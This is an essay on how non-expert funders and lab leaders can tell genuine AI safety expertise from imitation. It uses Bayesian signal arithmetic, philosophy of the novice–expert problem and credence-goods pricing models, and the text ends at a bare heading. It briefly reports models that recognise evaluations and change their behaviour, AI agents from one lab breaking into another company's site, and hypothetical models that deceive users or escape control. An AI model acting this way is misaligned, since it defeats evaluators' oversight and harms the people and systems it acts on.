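# How funders and lab leaders can identify genuine AI safety expertise they do not possess

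## What buyers of safety work need to know and cannot check

AI safety is research and engineering aimed at keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Philanthropists and AI companies pay for much of this work, and many of the people who approve the funding have no training in it. Here, a *buyer* is a funder or lab leader who pays for safety work but cannot judge it without help. A *claimant* is a person or team that claims to have safety expertise, whether or not the claim is true.

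*Genuine expertise* is the ability to get safety problems right more reliably than outsiders do, including new problems, since anyone can memorise the answers to old ones. *Imitation* is having the outward marks of expertise without that ability. The buyer has to tell them apart using only what an outsider can see.

### Two buyers

A hypothetical philanthropist ran the finance department of an AI company in its early years and became rich from her shares. She wants to give $2 million to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. She has two proposals. One team wants to build a detector that reads a model's internal numbers as it runs and raises an alarm when the model is deceiving its user. The other wants to change the training process to give the model less incentive to deceive anyone. Both proposals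 include a professor's endorsement, a chart showing the new method outperforming older ones, and a page on limitations that seems frank. She cannot tell whether either chart measures anything that matters.

The other buyer is the chief executive of an AI lab with a few hundred staff, who needs a head of security. Security work keeps outsiders and disloyal insiders from stealing or tampering with what a company holds. At an AI lab, the main target is the model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. All three finalists have worked at well-known firms, hold professional certificates, and report that nobody broke in during their time there. The chief executive trained as a machine-learning researcher and can judge a machine-learning engineer in an hour, but that helps him very little in judging security candidates.

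### Why failure can stay hidden

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the theft can go unnoticed. After a year without a known breach, a chief executive can't tell whether the company's defences were good, nobody tried to get in, or somebody got in undetected.

Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. Even after a thousand failed break-ins, the next attempt could succeed. A mathematical proof can establish that a design withstands every attack of a defined kind, but real attackers are not limited to that kind.

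Herley also observed that a break-in would refute a security chief's claim that the present defences are sufficient, but nobody can refute the claim that some further measure is necessary, because nobody can show that the company would have stayed safe without it. As he said in an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, "If I tell you something is insecure, you can't ever prove me wrong." A candidate who always asks for more controls and a bigger budget may be wise or clueless, and later events will not prove him wrong in either case.

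Herley wrote about computer security, but the asymmetry seems to carry over to alignment. A developer who catches a model deceiving a user knows that something is wrong. Good behaviour in ten thousand tests is weaker evidence, because users will put the model in situations that no tester thought of. Models also pose a difficulty that locks and firewalls do not. Some can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A clean test result may then show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. If the philanthropist funds the detector and it raises no alarm for two years, that could mean either that the model told the truth throughout or that the detector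 cannot pick up its lies.

Failures sometimes become public, but buyers can still find it hard to learn from them. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in outside analysts, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Redwood had received $36 million the previous November from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that its early bets in the field "have aged really well". The breach is decent evidence that Coefficient picked an important subject, but much weaker evidence that it picked the right team, because such an accident makes every AI safety group look far-sighted, including any that do poor work. OpenAI's decision to bring in Redwood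 is more direct evidence of competence, though it is still another buyer's judgement.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge the quality of a *search good*, such as a coat in a shop, before paying. A buyer learns the quality of an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, by using it. A *credence good* is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. After a car repair, for example, the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Economists have built formal models of what sellers of credence goods do with their advantage over buyers.

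Buyers can check some safety work without expertise, but not all of it. If a consultant breaks into a lab's network and reads the chief executive's salary back to him, he needs no training to see that the consultant found a real hole, but he still does not know how many the consultant missed. Similarly, an alignment researcher who makes a model misbehave on demand has something to show a layman, while one who says the model will not misbehave has much less. Models that will not deceive people in future and weights that nobody will steal are what buyers most want, but they are credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after purchase.

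### Claimants who look alike

The chief executive's three finalists could have nearly identical CVs even if only one of them can protect the lab. Suppose the first is a genuine expert, the second honestly but wrongly believes he can protect the lab, and the third is a bluffer who knows he can't and hopes nobody will find out. The second and third are both imitators in the sense used here, which covers honest self-delusion as well as deceit.

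Some people who claim expertise are honest but mistaken, and buyers can easily overlook this possibility. Hidden failure probably produces many such people, because they lack the same feedback that buyers do. Someone may have spent ten years guarding a company that no serious attacker wanted to rob, and have taken the lack of incidents as proof that his methods worked. An alignment team can make the same mistake if it tests its deception detector only on examples it wrote itself. The detector does well and the team sincerely believes in it, but nobody has learned how it would perform on a model with its own reasons to deceive.

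Competence and honesty are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one may be worthless for judging the other. A buyer who is good at spotting lies will catch some bluffers, but that skill won't help with the mistaken finalist, who believes what he says. The limitations page in each alignment proposal may offer some evidence of candour, but very little about whether the method works.

Experts can also be dishonest. An excellent researcher may leave failed runs out of a chart, and a skilled head of security may exaggerate a threat to win a larger budget. Both would pass even a rigorous test of their skill, so a buyer who wants reliable advice needs separate evidence of skill and honesty.

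### How much a signal is worth

A *signal* is anything a buyer can observe about a claimant that might bear on expertise, such as a degree, a prize, a confident manner or a solved test problem. What the buyer should make of it depends on two quantities. The *base rate* is the share of genuine experts among all claimants before the buyer has seen any signal. The *diagnostic value* is how much more often genuine experts show the signal than imitators do; statisticians call it the likelihood ratio. The rule that joins them is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in the form of odds:

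odds after the signal = odds before the signal × diagnostic value

Suppose that 1 claimant in 10 is genuine, so that the odds before any signal are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 90% of genuine experts show a certain signal, and 50% of imitators show it too. The diagnostic value is 90/50, or 1.8, and the odds rise to 1.8 to 9, which is 1 to 5. A claimant with the signal has 1 chance in 6 of being genuine. Now let only 5% of imitators show the signal and leave everything else alone. The diagnostic value becomes 18, the odds become 18 to 9, and the chance is 2 in 3. Counting heads among 200 claimants gives the same answers:

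| Signal | Genuine experts who show it (of 20) | Imitators who show it (of 180) | Chance that a claimant who shows it is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of imitators show it | 18 | 90 | 18 in 108, or 1 in 6 |
| 5% of imitators show it | 18 | 9 | 18 in 27, or 2 in 3 |

The figures are illustrative, but the same calculation works with any others. Buyers naturally ask how many genuine experts have a given signal, which is 90% in both rows. The rows differ only in the share of imitators who have it, which buyers seldom ask about. If the philanthropist divided $20 million evenly among ten claimants because each showed the weaker signal, she should expect about $3.3 million to reach genuine experts.

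A buyer can learn more from the absence of a weak signal than from its presence, so such signals are useful for rejecting claimants but a poor basis for choosing them. Of the 200 claimants, 2 genuine experts and 90 imitators lack the weaker signal, so a claimant without it has about a 1 in 46 chance of being genuine.

Four weak signals, each with a diagnostic value of 1.8, would together raise the chance from 1 in 10 to slightly better than even if they were independent, meaning that an imitator who shows one is no more likely to show another. But a famous employer, a professor's endorsement and an invitation to speak often come from the same circle of people, so a buyer who counts them as three signals may have only one.

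Passing a standard set of randomness tests is a real example, from cryptography, of a signal with hardly any diagnostic value. It shows that a scheme's output looks random, but not that an attacker can't reproduce that output, so a worthless scheme can pass as easily as a sound one. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audits 12 published studies that derive secret keys from biology, checking two security claims in each. It rates 14 of the 24 claims unsupported and the other 10 only partially supported. In several cases, the designers had presented a pass on the randomness tests as evidence of strength. Twelve studies from one area of cryptography don't establish how common this mistake is elsewhere, but they do show that an impressive technical result can be irrelevant, which is what the philanthropist fears about her two charts.

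She has been trying to decide which of the two proposals is better, but she also needs to be able to turn both down. If 1 claimant in 10 is genuine and the two teams are unrelated, the chance that both are imitators is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. She could hire an *evaluator*, a third person who judges claimants on the buyer's behalf, but she would have the same difficulty identifying a good one. The government's experts may not have time for her either. Berger told Smith that the public AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

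### The new money of 2026

The difficulty is old, but in late 2026 a great deal of money is about to pass to people in the philanthropist's position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and began trading the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. But Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, without legal force, and the founders have yet to settle amounts, timing or recipients. They may also have to wait up to a year to sell their shares.

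Besides the founders' pledges, Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company's matching programme could add some $53 billion. Outside safety researchers will probably get little from the fund. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic means to keep much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, inside the company, and that it named the labour market as one possible use for the fund. Employees seem a more likely source of money. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), many founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as AI safety and global health.

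The most quoted forecast, by Berger, is about $40 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth. Berger based it on an estimate by Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). She estimated that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners spend 10% of that each year, they will spend $37 billion, which Berger rounded to "$40-ish billion". *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) rightly called the figure a modelled projection, not a commitment.

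So far only half of its condition has been met. In September, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and by 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The $40 billion also covers every cause, from vaccines to animal welfare. AI safety's share is unknown, but even 2% would be $800 million a year. For comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

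People who have never made a grant will do much of the deciding. Berger told Smith that Anthropic's donors were simply a collection of individuals, and that he had "basically no idea" how much of their money would come through Coefficient. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, many of whom cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They therefore have a few months to work out how to choose what to fund.

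A sudden rise in funding will probably leave buyers choosing from a worse pool. It is likely to attract imitators faster than it produces experts, because genuine expertise takes years to acquire and an imitator can write a proposal in a week. Only 5% of imitators show the stronger signal in the table. But if the share of genuine experts in the pool fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, the chance that a candidate with that signal is an expert would fall from 2 in 3 to slightly less than 1 in 2.

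## Philosophical arguments on whether a novice can pick an expert

Funders and lab leaders face what philosophers call the *novice–expert problem*, the question of whether someone without expertise can have good grounds for trusting one claimed expert over another. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The layman would have to question both about health and disease, and he could not judge their answers. Socrates concludes that only another doctor can expose the pretender.

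The philosopher John Hardwig gave the problem its modern form in papers published in 1985 and 1991. He accepted that a layman can gain knowledge from an expert, but called the layman's trust "blind" because he lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a patient who lacks the doctor's reasons for a diagnosis may still have his own reasons to think the doctor has good ones. If so, a funder or lab leader who cannot judge safety work may still be able to judge the people who do it.

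### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman defines an *objective expert* as someone who holds many true beliefs about a field and has the skill to answer new questions in it correctly. A *reputational expert* is someone many people believe, rightly or wrongly, to be an objective expert. Goldman also recognises a weaker sense of "expert", for a person who knows the literature and everyone's arguments but may be largely wrong about the main questions. Such a person could discuss every recent alignment paper and still be an imitator.

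Researchers often judge a colleague by comparing his answers with their own, as the chief executive does when he interviews a machine-learning engineer. A novice has no answers to compare, or too little confidence in them to rely on the comparison. Goldman also assumes that the novice must decide before he has time to become an expert.

Most steps in an expert's argument are *esoteric* statements, which a novice cannot check, rather than *exoteric* ones, which anyone can. Goldman's main idea is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 a layman could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, laymen can infer that she has some method they lack, even if they have no idea what it is.

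Luck is a poor explanation for a correct answer when a question has countless possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the moon. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner cannot say what would fix it, but he can feel the cold air once it is repaired.

A novice can check an eclipse prediction on the predicted date, but many of the most important claims in AI safety have no such date. "I can break into your network by Friday" becomes exoteric, meaning a novice can check it, on Friday. "This model will never deceive its users" never becomes exoteric if it is true, because the model could always deceive someone later.

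### Winning an argument

Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between rival experts: how they perform in argument, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties appraise them, what interests and biases they have, and how good their track records are.

Suppose one of two experts has an apparent rebuttal for everything her opponent says, while he never answers her evidence. A novice cannot tell whether her rebuttals are sound, but Goldman takes the pattern as some evidence that she knows more, and so that her conclusion is more likely to be right. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people can sell it for a high price, as they can in court. The same warning seems to apply to a pitch for a $2 million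 grant.

Grundmann, in the handbook chapter *Experts*, doubts that performance in argument is substantial evidence of expertise. He describes a German television debate of January 2019 about the harm done by low levels of nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, was quick-witted and appealed to common sense, arguing that if such small doses were toxic, regular smokers, who inhale far more, would die within months. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann argued awkwardly, citing numbers and many studies. Both men were professors, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides. Wichmann studied their toxic effects, and the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared his view.

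The case shows how a viewer could go wrong by trusting the better talker. But it does not independently test Grundmann's advice to follow the scientific consensus, because he sides with Wichmann on the basis of that consensus.

### When a second endorsement adds evidence

Köhler wrote a paper before the debate, and 113 people, most of them doctors, co-signed it. Goldman's analysis implies that this number means little until one knows whether they would have signed even if Köhler were wrong. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more about the question from the followers, even though each of them is as reliable as the guru.

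Goldman proves this with Bayes' theorem. In terms of diagnostic value, his result is:

value of both opinions = value of the first × (chance that the second person agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that he agrees if the first is wrong)

A blind follower always agrees with the first person, right or wrong, so both chances are 100%, the fraction is 1, and his opinion adds nothing. The same holds for someone who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the first person is right. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

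Suppose a professor would endorse 60% of genuine alignment teams and 20% of imitators. Her endorsement has a diagnostic value of 3, so if 1 team in 10 is genuine, it raises a team's chance of being genuine to 1 in 4. If a colleague co-signs 80% of her endorsements, whether or not the team is genuine, his signature leaves the chance at 1 in 4. Now suppose he reads the proposals himself and, among the teams she has endorsed, co-signs for 80% of the genuine ones but only 40% of the imitators. The two signatures together have a diagnostic value of 6, and the chance rises to 2 in 5.

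The colleague may start from the professor's opinion and still add evidence if, Goldman argues, he could have caught her mistake had she made one. For instance, he may have looked for flaws she had not considered and found that none held up. Goldman thinks a novice may often presume this much independence among scientists, who tend to criticise one another, so near-unanimity deserves weight. When opinion is more evenly split, a small group of reliable and independent people can outweigh a larger one. Goldman also warns that people who work in the same field often take their views from the same third person. This is a serious worry in AI safety, a small field where many evaluators have ties to one another.

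Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objected that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Some followers are good at recognising experts, so their choice of guru is evidence in the guru's favour, even if they then agree with everything the guru says.

Goldman's formula can accommodate this case. If the novice is unsure how reliable the guru is, and the follower tends to choose reliable gurus, then the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. The fraction is then above 1, so his agreement adds evidence. Later followers who join only because others have joined still add none. Coady draws on economists' work on *information cascades*, in which people copy those before them and ignore their own evidence. So a foundation that has picked good teams in the past gives a buyer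 some evidence when it backs a new one, even if nobody there understands the technical details. A second foundation that joins because the first one did adds no further evidence.

### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. A university awards a degree when its examiners judge that the student has mastered the methods and beliefs they consider basic to the field. The degree is therefore no more reliable than the examiners' own understanding of the subject. Phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, could have set rigorous exams, but passing them would not have shown that a student could judge character.

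Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. If only one of two rival experts has a reason to lie, the novice should lean towards the other. Money can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, which found that 38% of published studies of new cancer drugs with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap gives readers good reason to ask who paid for a study, although it does not prove that money distorted anyone's judgement, since companies may sponsor research on the drugs that look most promising. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for funds may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and a novice who asks another member of the field for a second opinion may hear the same exaggeration.

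Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that conflicting interests are pervasive in dealings between experts and novices. He uses the term *strategic expertise context* for a situation in which both sides know which of them is the expert, and their interests diverge enough to give the novice some reason for doubt. His examples include a scientist seeking a grant and specialist employees dealing with their managers, so the term covers the situations of both the philanthropist and the chief executive. Much philosophical work on testimony starts from a stranger with no obvious motive to mislead, such as a passer-by giving directions. Guerrero denies that its conclusions apply to strategic cases.

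Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A juror has no chance to look up expert witnesses' past predictions, but someone with more time may be able to verify a few experts this way. He can then extend some trust to the people they trained or vouch for. A funder or lab leader who has tested one evaluator well could therefore use that evaluator's judgment to assess many untested claimants. Grundmann is less hopeful that novices can check track records, because some disciplines produce few predictions and scientists confirm many others in laboratories, where the results often mean nothing to a layman.

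### Later criteria

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is the most optimistic of these philosophers. She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily assess the scientific testimony on climate change. She ranks speakers by expertise, from laypeople, through science graduates and people with doctorates in other fields, up to active researchers and the leaders of the field. She says laypeople should also look for dishonesty, evasion of peer review, and "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. In her example, a man says that there are no fossils of forms between one species and another, a palaeontologist lists the known ancestors of whales, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows no palaeontology can still notice that he hasn't answered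 the objection.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree. This can work for a citizen with a question about climate change, because scientists agree about it. But a funder who waited for a consensus on how to align AI systems would have to leave others to fund most of the research that might produce one.

In 2020, Johnny Brennan urged novices to examine how they judge reliability, but he acknowledged that they may struggle to tell who belongs to a field. His example is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan considers him an outsider to climate science but asks how a novice could know that. The question is hard because climate science draws heavily on physics. The same question arises when a professor of machine learning comments on alignment.

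Grundmann defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a field than most people do, reasons better from it, and meets an adequate absolute standard. He argues that fraud, bias or a vested interest should lower a layman's trust, but that a clean record does little to show competence, because plenty of people without expertise are honest and impartial. He also rejects the idea that a person who can teach a subject must understand it, since people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. A failure to explain does not rule out expertise either, since the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan reached many correct results that he could not prove.

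Grundmann advises laymen to accept working scientists as experts in a minimal sense and to side with the large majority of them. He says laymen should withdraw that trust if they learn that fraud or political pressure has corrupted a field. This advice suits someone deciding what to believe about nitrogen oxides. It helps the philanthropist much less, because both of her teams could consist of working scientists while the field has reached no consensus on either method.

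### Do the criteria only extend existing trust?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) agrees that such criteria are sensible and thinks people already use them. But he argues that they cannot help a novice who does not know whom to trust, because applying them well takes expertise the novice lacks.

Novices struggle to judge whether experts are independent enough, because scientists rely on one another constantly. Co-authors often cannot repeat each other's part of the work, and a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Some dependence is therefore healthy, and only someone who knows the field can say when there is too much. Conflicts of interest are also hard to judge. Climate sceptics may take money from oil companies, but they reply that climate scientists need grants and want prestige, and a novice who is unsure whom to believe cannot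 easily weigh one pressure against the other. Both sides can also point to people with excellent credentials. Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges a field other than his own, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. If trained experts are unreliable when they do this, he sees no reason to expect better from novices.

Levy argues that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. People who trust a dissenting institute trust its experts in the same way that others trust experts at well-known universities, and they may check credentials just as carefully. If a new AI donor starts out trusting the wrong circle of researchers, checking credentials this way will lead her to more of their associates.

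The argument is weaker where novices can see the outcome for themselves. Levy grants that a driver can compare two mechanics by their record of repairs, and that anyone can tell when ChatGPT is producing nonsense. He adds that a repair can work without having been necessary, which is the credence-good problem again. He also argues that easily read track records usually settle disputes early, so the disputes that persist are those that track records cannot settle.

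That last point fits a decades-long public controversy much better than a grant decision, where perhaps nobody has yet run the informative test and the funder has money to pay for one. For example, if a chief executive hires someone to break into the company's systems and that person tells him his own salary, he has evidence of their skill without having to trust a university or a journal. He does have to rule out a leak from the payroll office, but that takes ordinary caution rather than training in security.

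Levy's argument is strong again when the buyer uses what he could check to judge what he could not. Experts may disagree about how well a deception detector's score on planted lies predicts its performance on a model that has its own reasons to lie, and a novice cannot settle that disagreement from the score.

### Can money buy expertise?

Wentworth (2020), in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, a sequel to his essay *What Money Cannot Buy*, makes the pessimistic case. He argues that people with plenty of money run short of knowledge, and have to acquire it themselves because they cannot recognise the people who could sell it to them. Louis XV of France, one of the richest and most powerful men in the world, died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children by infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease. Thousands of healers claimed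 to have a remedy, and the king had no way to pick out the one that worked. Wentworth compares money and knowledge to the nitrogen and hydrogen needed to make ammonia. Once hydrogen runs short, extra nitrogen produces nothing.

The king did not need the farmer, because doctors could already protect people by deliberately infecting them with smallpox. This practice, called inoculation, was risky but usually produced a milder case. According to *fire with fire*, a history of inoculation, the Duke of Orleans decided in 1756 to have his children inoculated, and the king, his cousin, would neither approve nor forbid it. Hektoen International (2021) describes a long and bitter dispute among the doctors of the Paris medical faculty, which in 1768 favoured partial toleration. Louis XVI and his brother were inoculated after the old king's death.

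Effective protection had therefore been for sale in Paris for 18 years. A layman at court would still have had to choose between rival doctors, which supports Wentworth's general point. But he could have asked someone to count the deaths among inoculated and uninoculated people, then compared the two figures without knowing any medicine.

The obvious reply to Wentworth is that companies often hire good specialists whose expertise their managers could not test themselves. *"Just hiring people" is sometimes still actually possible*, published under the pseudonym lc (2022), makes this case with security as its main example. It responds to the investor Paul Graham's *design paradox*, in which managers without taste in design cannot tell which designers have it, so they hire someone who only appears to. lc's argument is that a company can pay outsiders to attack its systems and report what they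 found in terms an intelligent layman can follow, even though security looks harder to judge than design because its failures can stay hidden. lc put the price at about $20,000 per hacker for five days, and at hundreds of thousands of dollars for a team that imitates a foreign state for three months or more. A company that picks a poor testing firm can try others until one produces solid results.

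lc concedes that companies are often bad at choosing security chiefs, but mostly blames incentives. Many let the security chief arrange the tests, so he can choose lenient testers or warn his staff in advance. The testers want to be hired again and may soften the summary, which is the only part that executives read. A chief executive can fix some of this without knowing anything about security, by commissioning the tests himself and reading past the first page.

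Wentworth replied in the comments that he broadly agreed. He saw habits such as using outside attackers and watching for bad incentives as a skill that helps people recognise expertise in many fields. If he is right, a buyer does need some knowledge that money cannot simply replace, but much less than a security specialist has. However, lc made an exception for problems where failure is irrecoverable, and gave evaluating alignment solutions as the example. A company can replace a bad security chief and learn from the experience, but a funder may get no second attempt after an advanced AI system has escaped human control.

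### The philanthropist's two proposals

The philanthropist could ask each alignment team to criticise the other's proposal in writing and then answer the other's criticism. She could not judge the science, but she could notice if a team ignored an objection or merely repeated itself, and she should count that against the team. But two well-prepared teams would both avoid these mistakes, so she would learn little from a good performance.

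She can learn more about the endorsements by calling the two professors and asking each how many alignment teams sought his support last year, how many he refused, and whether he read this proposal before he learned who else was backing it. If a professor endorses everyone who asks, his endorsement has a diagnostic value of 1, however eminent he is. Levy would point out that if she relies on his eminence, she is also trusting the university that appointed him.

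Both teams want her $2 million, so comparing their interests does little to help her choose between them. But that shared interest is a reason to discount both charts, because each team presumably chose the tests and the older methods it compared its own against. A chart from someone with no stake in the result would be better evidence.

A track record could help the philanthropist most, but it may favour the detector team because that team's claim is easier to test. An outsider could train some models to lie about particular subjects, keep the list secret, and ask the team to say which models were lying. The philanthropist could check the answers herself. The other team claims to give models less incentive to deceive, which is harder to demonstrate because a model that behaves honestly may still be hiding an intention to deceive. If she funds whichever team can pass a test, she may reject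 the method that works better.

Goldman asks only which of two rivals deserves more trust, but a team could look better than its rival on all five kinds of evidence and still be an imitator. The philanthropist is free to fund neither, so she needs to set a minimum standard for funding before she compares the two.

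## Economic models of sellers whose work the buyer cannot judge

Economists who study credence goods examine what a seller gains by cheating and how to pay sellers so that honest work is at least as profitable. Their models are useful to a buyer of safety work, who may be unable to judge a review but can still see the prices and write a contract.

Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973. Other economists then built many models of markets for such goods, with conflicting results. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) showed that one simple model could reproduce most of those results. In the model, a customer knows that he has a problem, but not whether it is minor or major. A cheap treatment fixes only a minor problem, while an expensive one fixes either. The seller finds out which problem the customer has, recommends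 a treatment, carries one out and sends a bill.

The seller can cheat in three ways. *Overtreatment* is giving the expensive treatment to a customer who needed only the cheap one, and *undertreatment* is giving the cheap treatment to a customer who needed the expensive one. *Overcharging* is providing the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. In the model, the customer notices only undertreatment, because it leaves his problem unfixed.

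### A worked example

Suppose an AI lab wants an outside firm to review each new model before release. A shallow review, which runs standard tests, costs the firm 2, in units of $10,000. A deep review, in which specialists spend weeks trying to make the model misbehave, costs 6. Half of all models need a deep review, and only the firm can tell which. The table shows the firm's profit if it charges 4 for a shallow review and 8 for a deep one, and if it charges a flat 6 for either.

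| What the firm does | Its cost | Profit at prices of 4 and 8 | Profit at a flat price of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow review, billed as shallow | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deep review, billed as deep | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Shallow review, billed as deep | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If the lab can't see which review the firm did, the firm earns 6 by faking a deep review and only 2 by doing one. If the lab can see which review it got and could prove it in court, a condition called *verifiability*, the firm can't fake a deep review. At prices of 4 and 8, it then earns 2 from either review, so it has no motive to recommend the wrong one.

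To remove the firm's financial reason to favor one review over the other, the margins must be equal in money, not in percentages. If a shallow review costs the firm 2 and a deep one costs 6, a 50% markup gives prices of 3 and 9. The firm then earns 1 on a shallow review and 3 on a deep one, so it always recommends the deep one. At prices of 4 and 7, it earns 2 and 1, so it always recommends the shallow one. A buyer who knows the costs can therefore predict the advice from the price list.

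The other remedy is *liability*, which means that the firm cannot get away with a shallow review when the model needed a deep one. The lab no longer has to see the work, and a flat price of 6 is enough. Because the price is flat, the firm gains nothing by claiming that a deep review was necessary, and doing an unnecessary one would cost it 4 more than a shallow review. The firm earns 4 on the half of its reviews that are shallow and nothing on the deep ones, for an average of 2. The lab pays an average of 6 under either remedy.

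Without liability, a firm paid a flat price has an incentive to do a shallow review every time. Research grants are usually flat payments without liability. The philanthropist will pay the team $2 million whether or not it works carefully, so she is relying on its conscience and its hope of another grant.

When neither condition holds, the firm always does the shallow review and bills for the deep one. Buyers expect this and will pay no more than a shallow review is worth. Suppose an adequate review is worth 10 to the lab, an inadequate one is worth nothing, and dealing with a firm takes up staff time worth 1. If half of models need a deep review, a shallow one is worth 5 on average. Competing firms will sell it for about 2, and half the reviews will be inadequate. If 80% of models need a deep review, a shallow one is worth only 2 on average but costs the lab 3, including staff time. The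 lab then buys nothing, although an honest deep review would have been worth having.

### Similar customers and a single seller

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's result that prices can keep sellers honest also requires customers to be alike and to accept treatment from whichever seller diagnoses them.

The second requirement matters under liability. At a flat price of 6, labs whose models need little work subsidise the others. A rival can offer only shallow reviews, at 4, and turn away any lab that needs a deep one. If a second diagnosis costs less than 2, labs will try the rival first. The flat-price firm is then left with the labs that need deep reviews, and must charge 8 to keep earning 2. On average, labs pay the same for reviews as before, but half of them now pay for two diagnoses.

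Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a monopolist may sell careful diagnosis to customers who probably have a minor problem, and sell everyone else the expensive treatment without a serious diagnosis. A dominant safety auditor could likewise sell its full package to every lab that looks risky, without properly checking whether the lab needs it.

### How far safety work meets the conditions

A lab can make work partly verifiable by asking for logs of every test, much as restorers of historic cars photograph each step for the owner. A layman could tell from the logs that somebody did six weeks of work, but not whether the tests were well chosen.

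He would also need to know the firm's costs to tell whether its margins were equal. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a model by Hilger in which customers do not know sellers' costs. In that model, sellers are not all honest, because some profit by copying the price list of others whose costs differ from theirs. A uniform hourly rate, which many garages charge, is a rough substitute. But a reviewer with no other clients waiting gains from every extra hour, as a taxi driver on a quiet night gains from a detour.

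Balafoutas and Kerschbamer judge liability to be the more robust of the two conditions in theory, and laboratory tests support this. Equal margins leave the seller indifferent between right and wrong advice, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent seller gives the right advice. A little spite or laziness would be enough to make him give the wrong advice.

Liability works only if failures come to light, and in safety work many do not. Guarantees are difficult even for car repairs. A bad repair may hold for months, so the guarantee has to last a long time. During that time the car may break down for other reasons, and a fully insured owner has less reason to look after it. A lab with a guaranteed review might likewise take less care over how it releases the model.

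Suppose the lab holds back the whole fee of 8 for a year, and pays only if nobody has found the review inadequate. Faking a deep review saves the firm 4, so the threat of losing 8 deters faking only if the chance of discovery is above one half. If the chance is 5%, the firm must stand to lose more than 80 to be deterred. That is ten times its fee and perhaps more than it owns, and no review firm could pay for the damage from an AI catastrophe.

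Tying pay to later findings therefore works much better if the buyer also pays somebody to look for them. The lab could offer a second team a bounty for each serious flaw that the first team missed. The bounty raises the chance of discovery, so a smaller penalty is enough.

### Sellers who are honest but wrong

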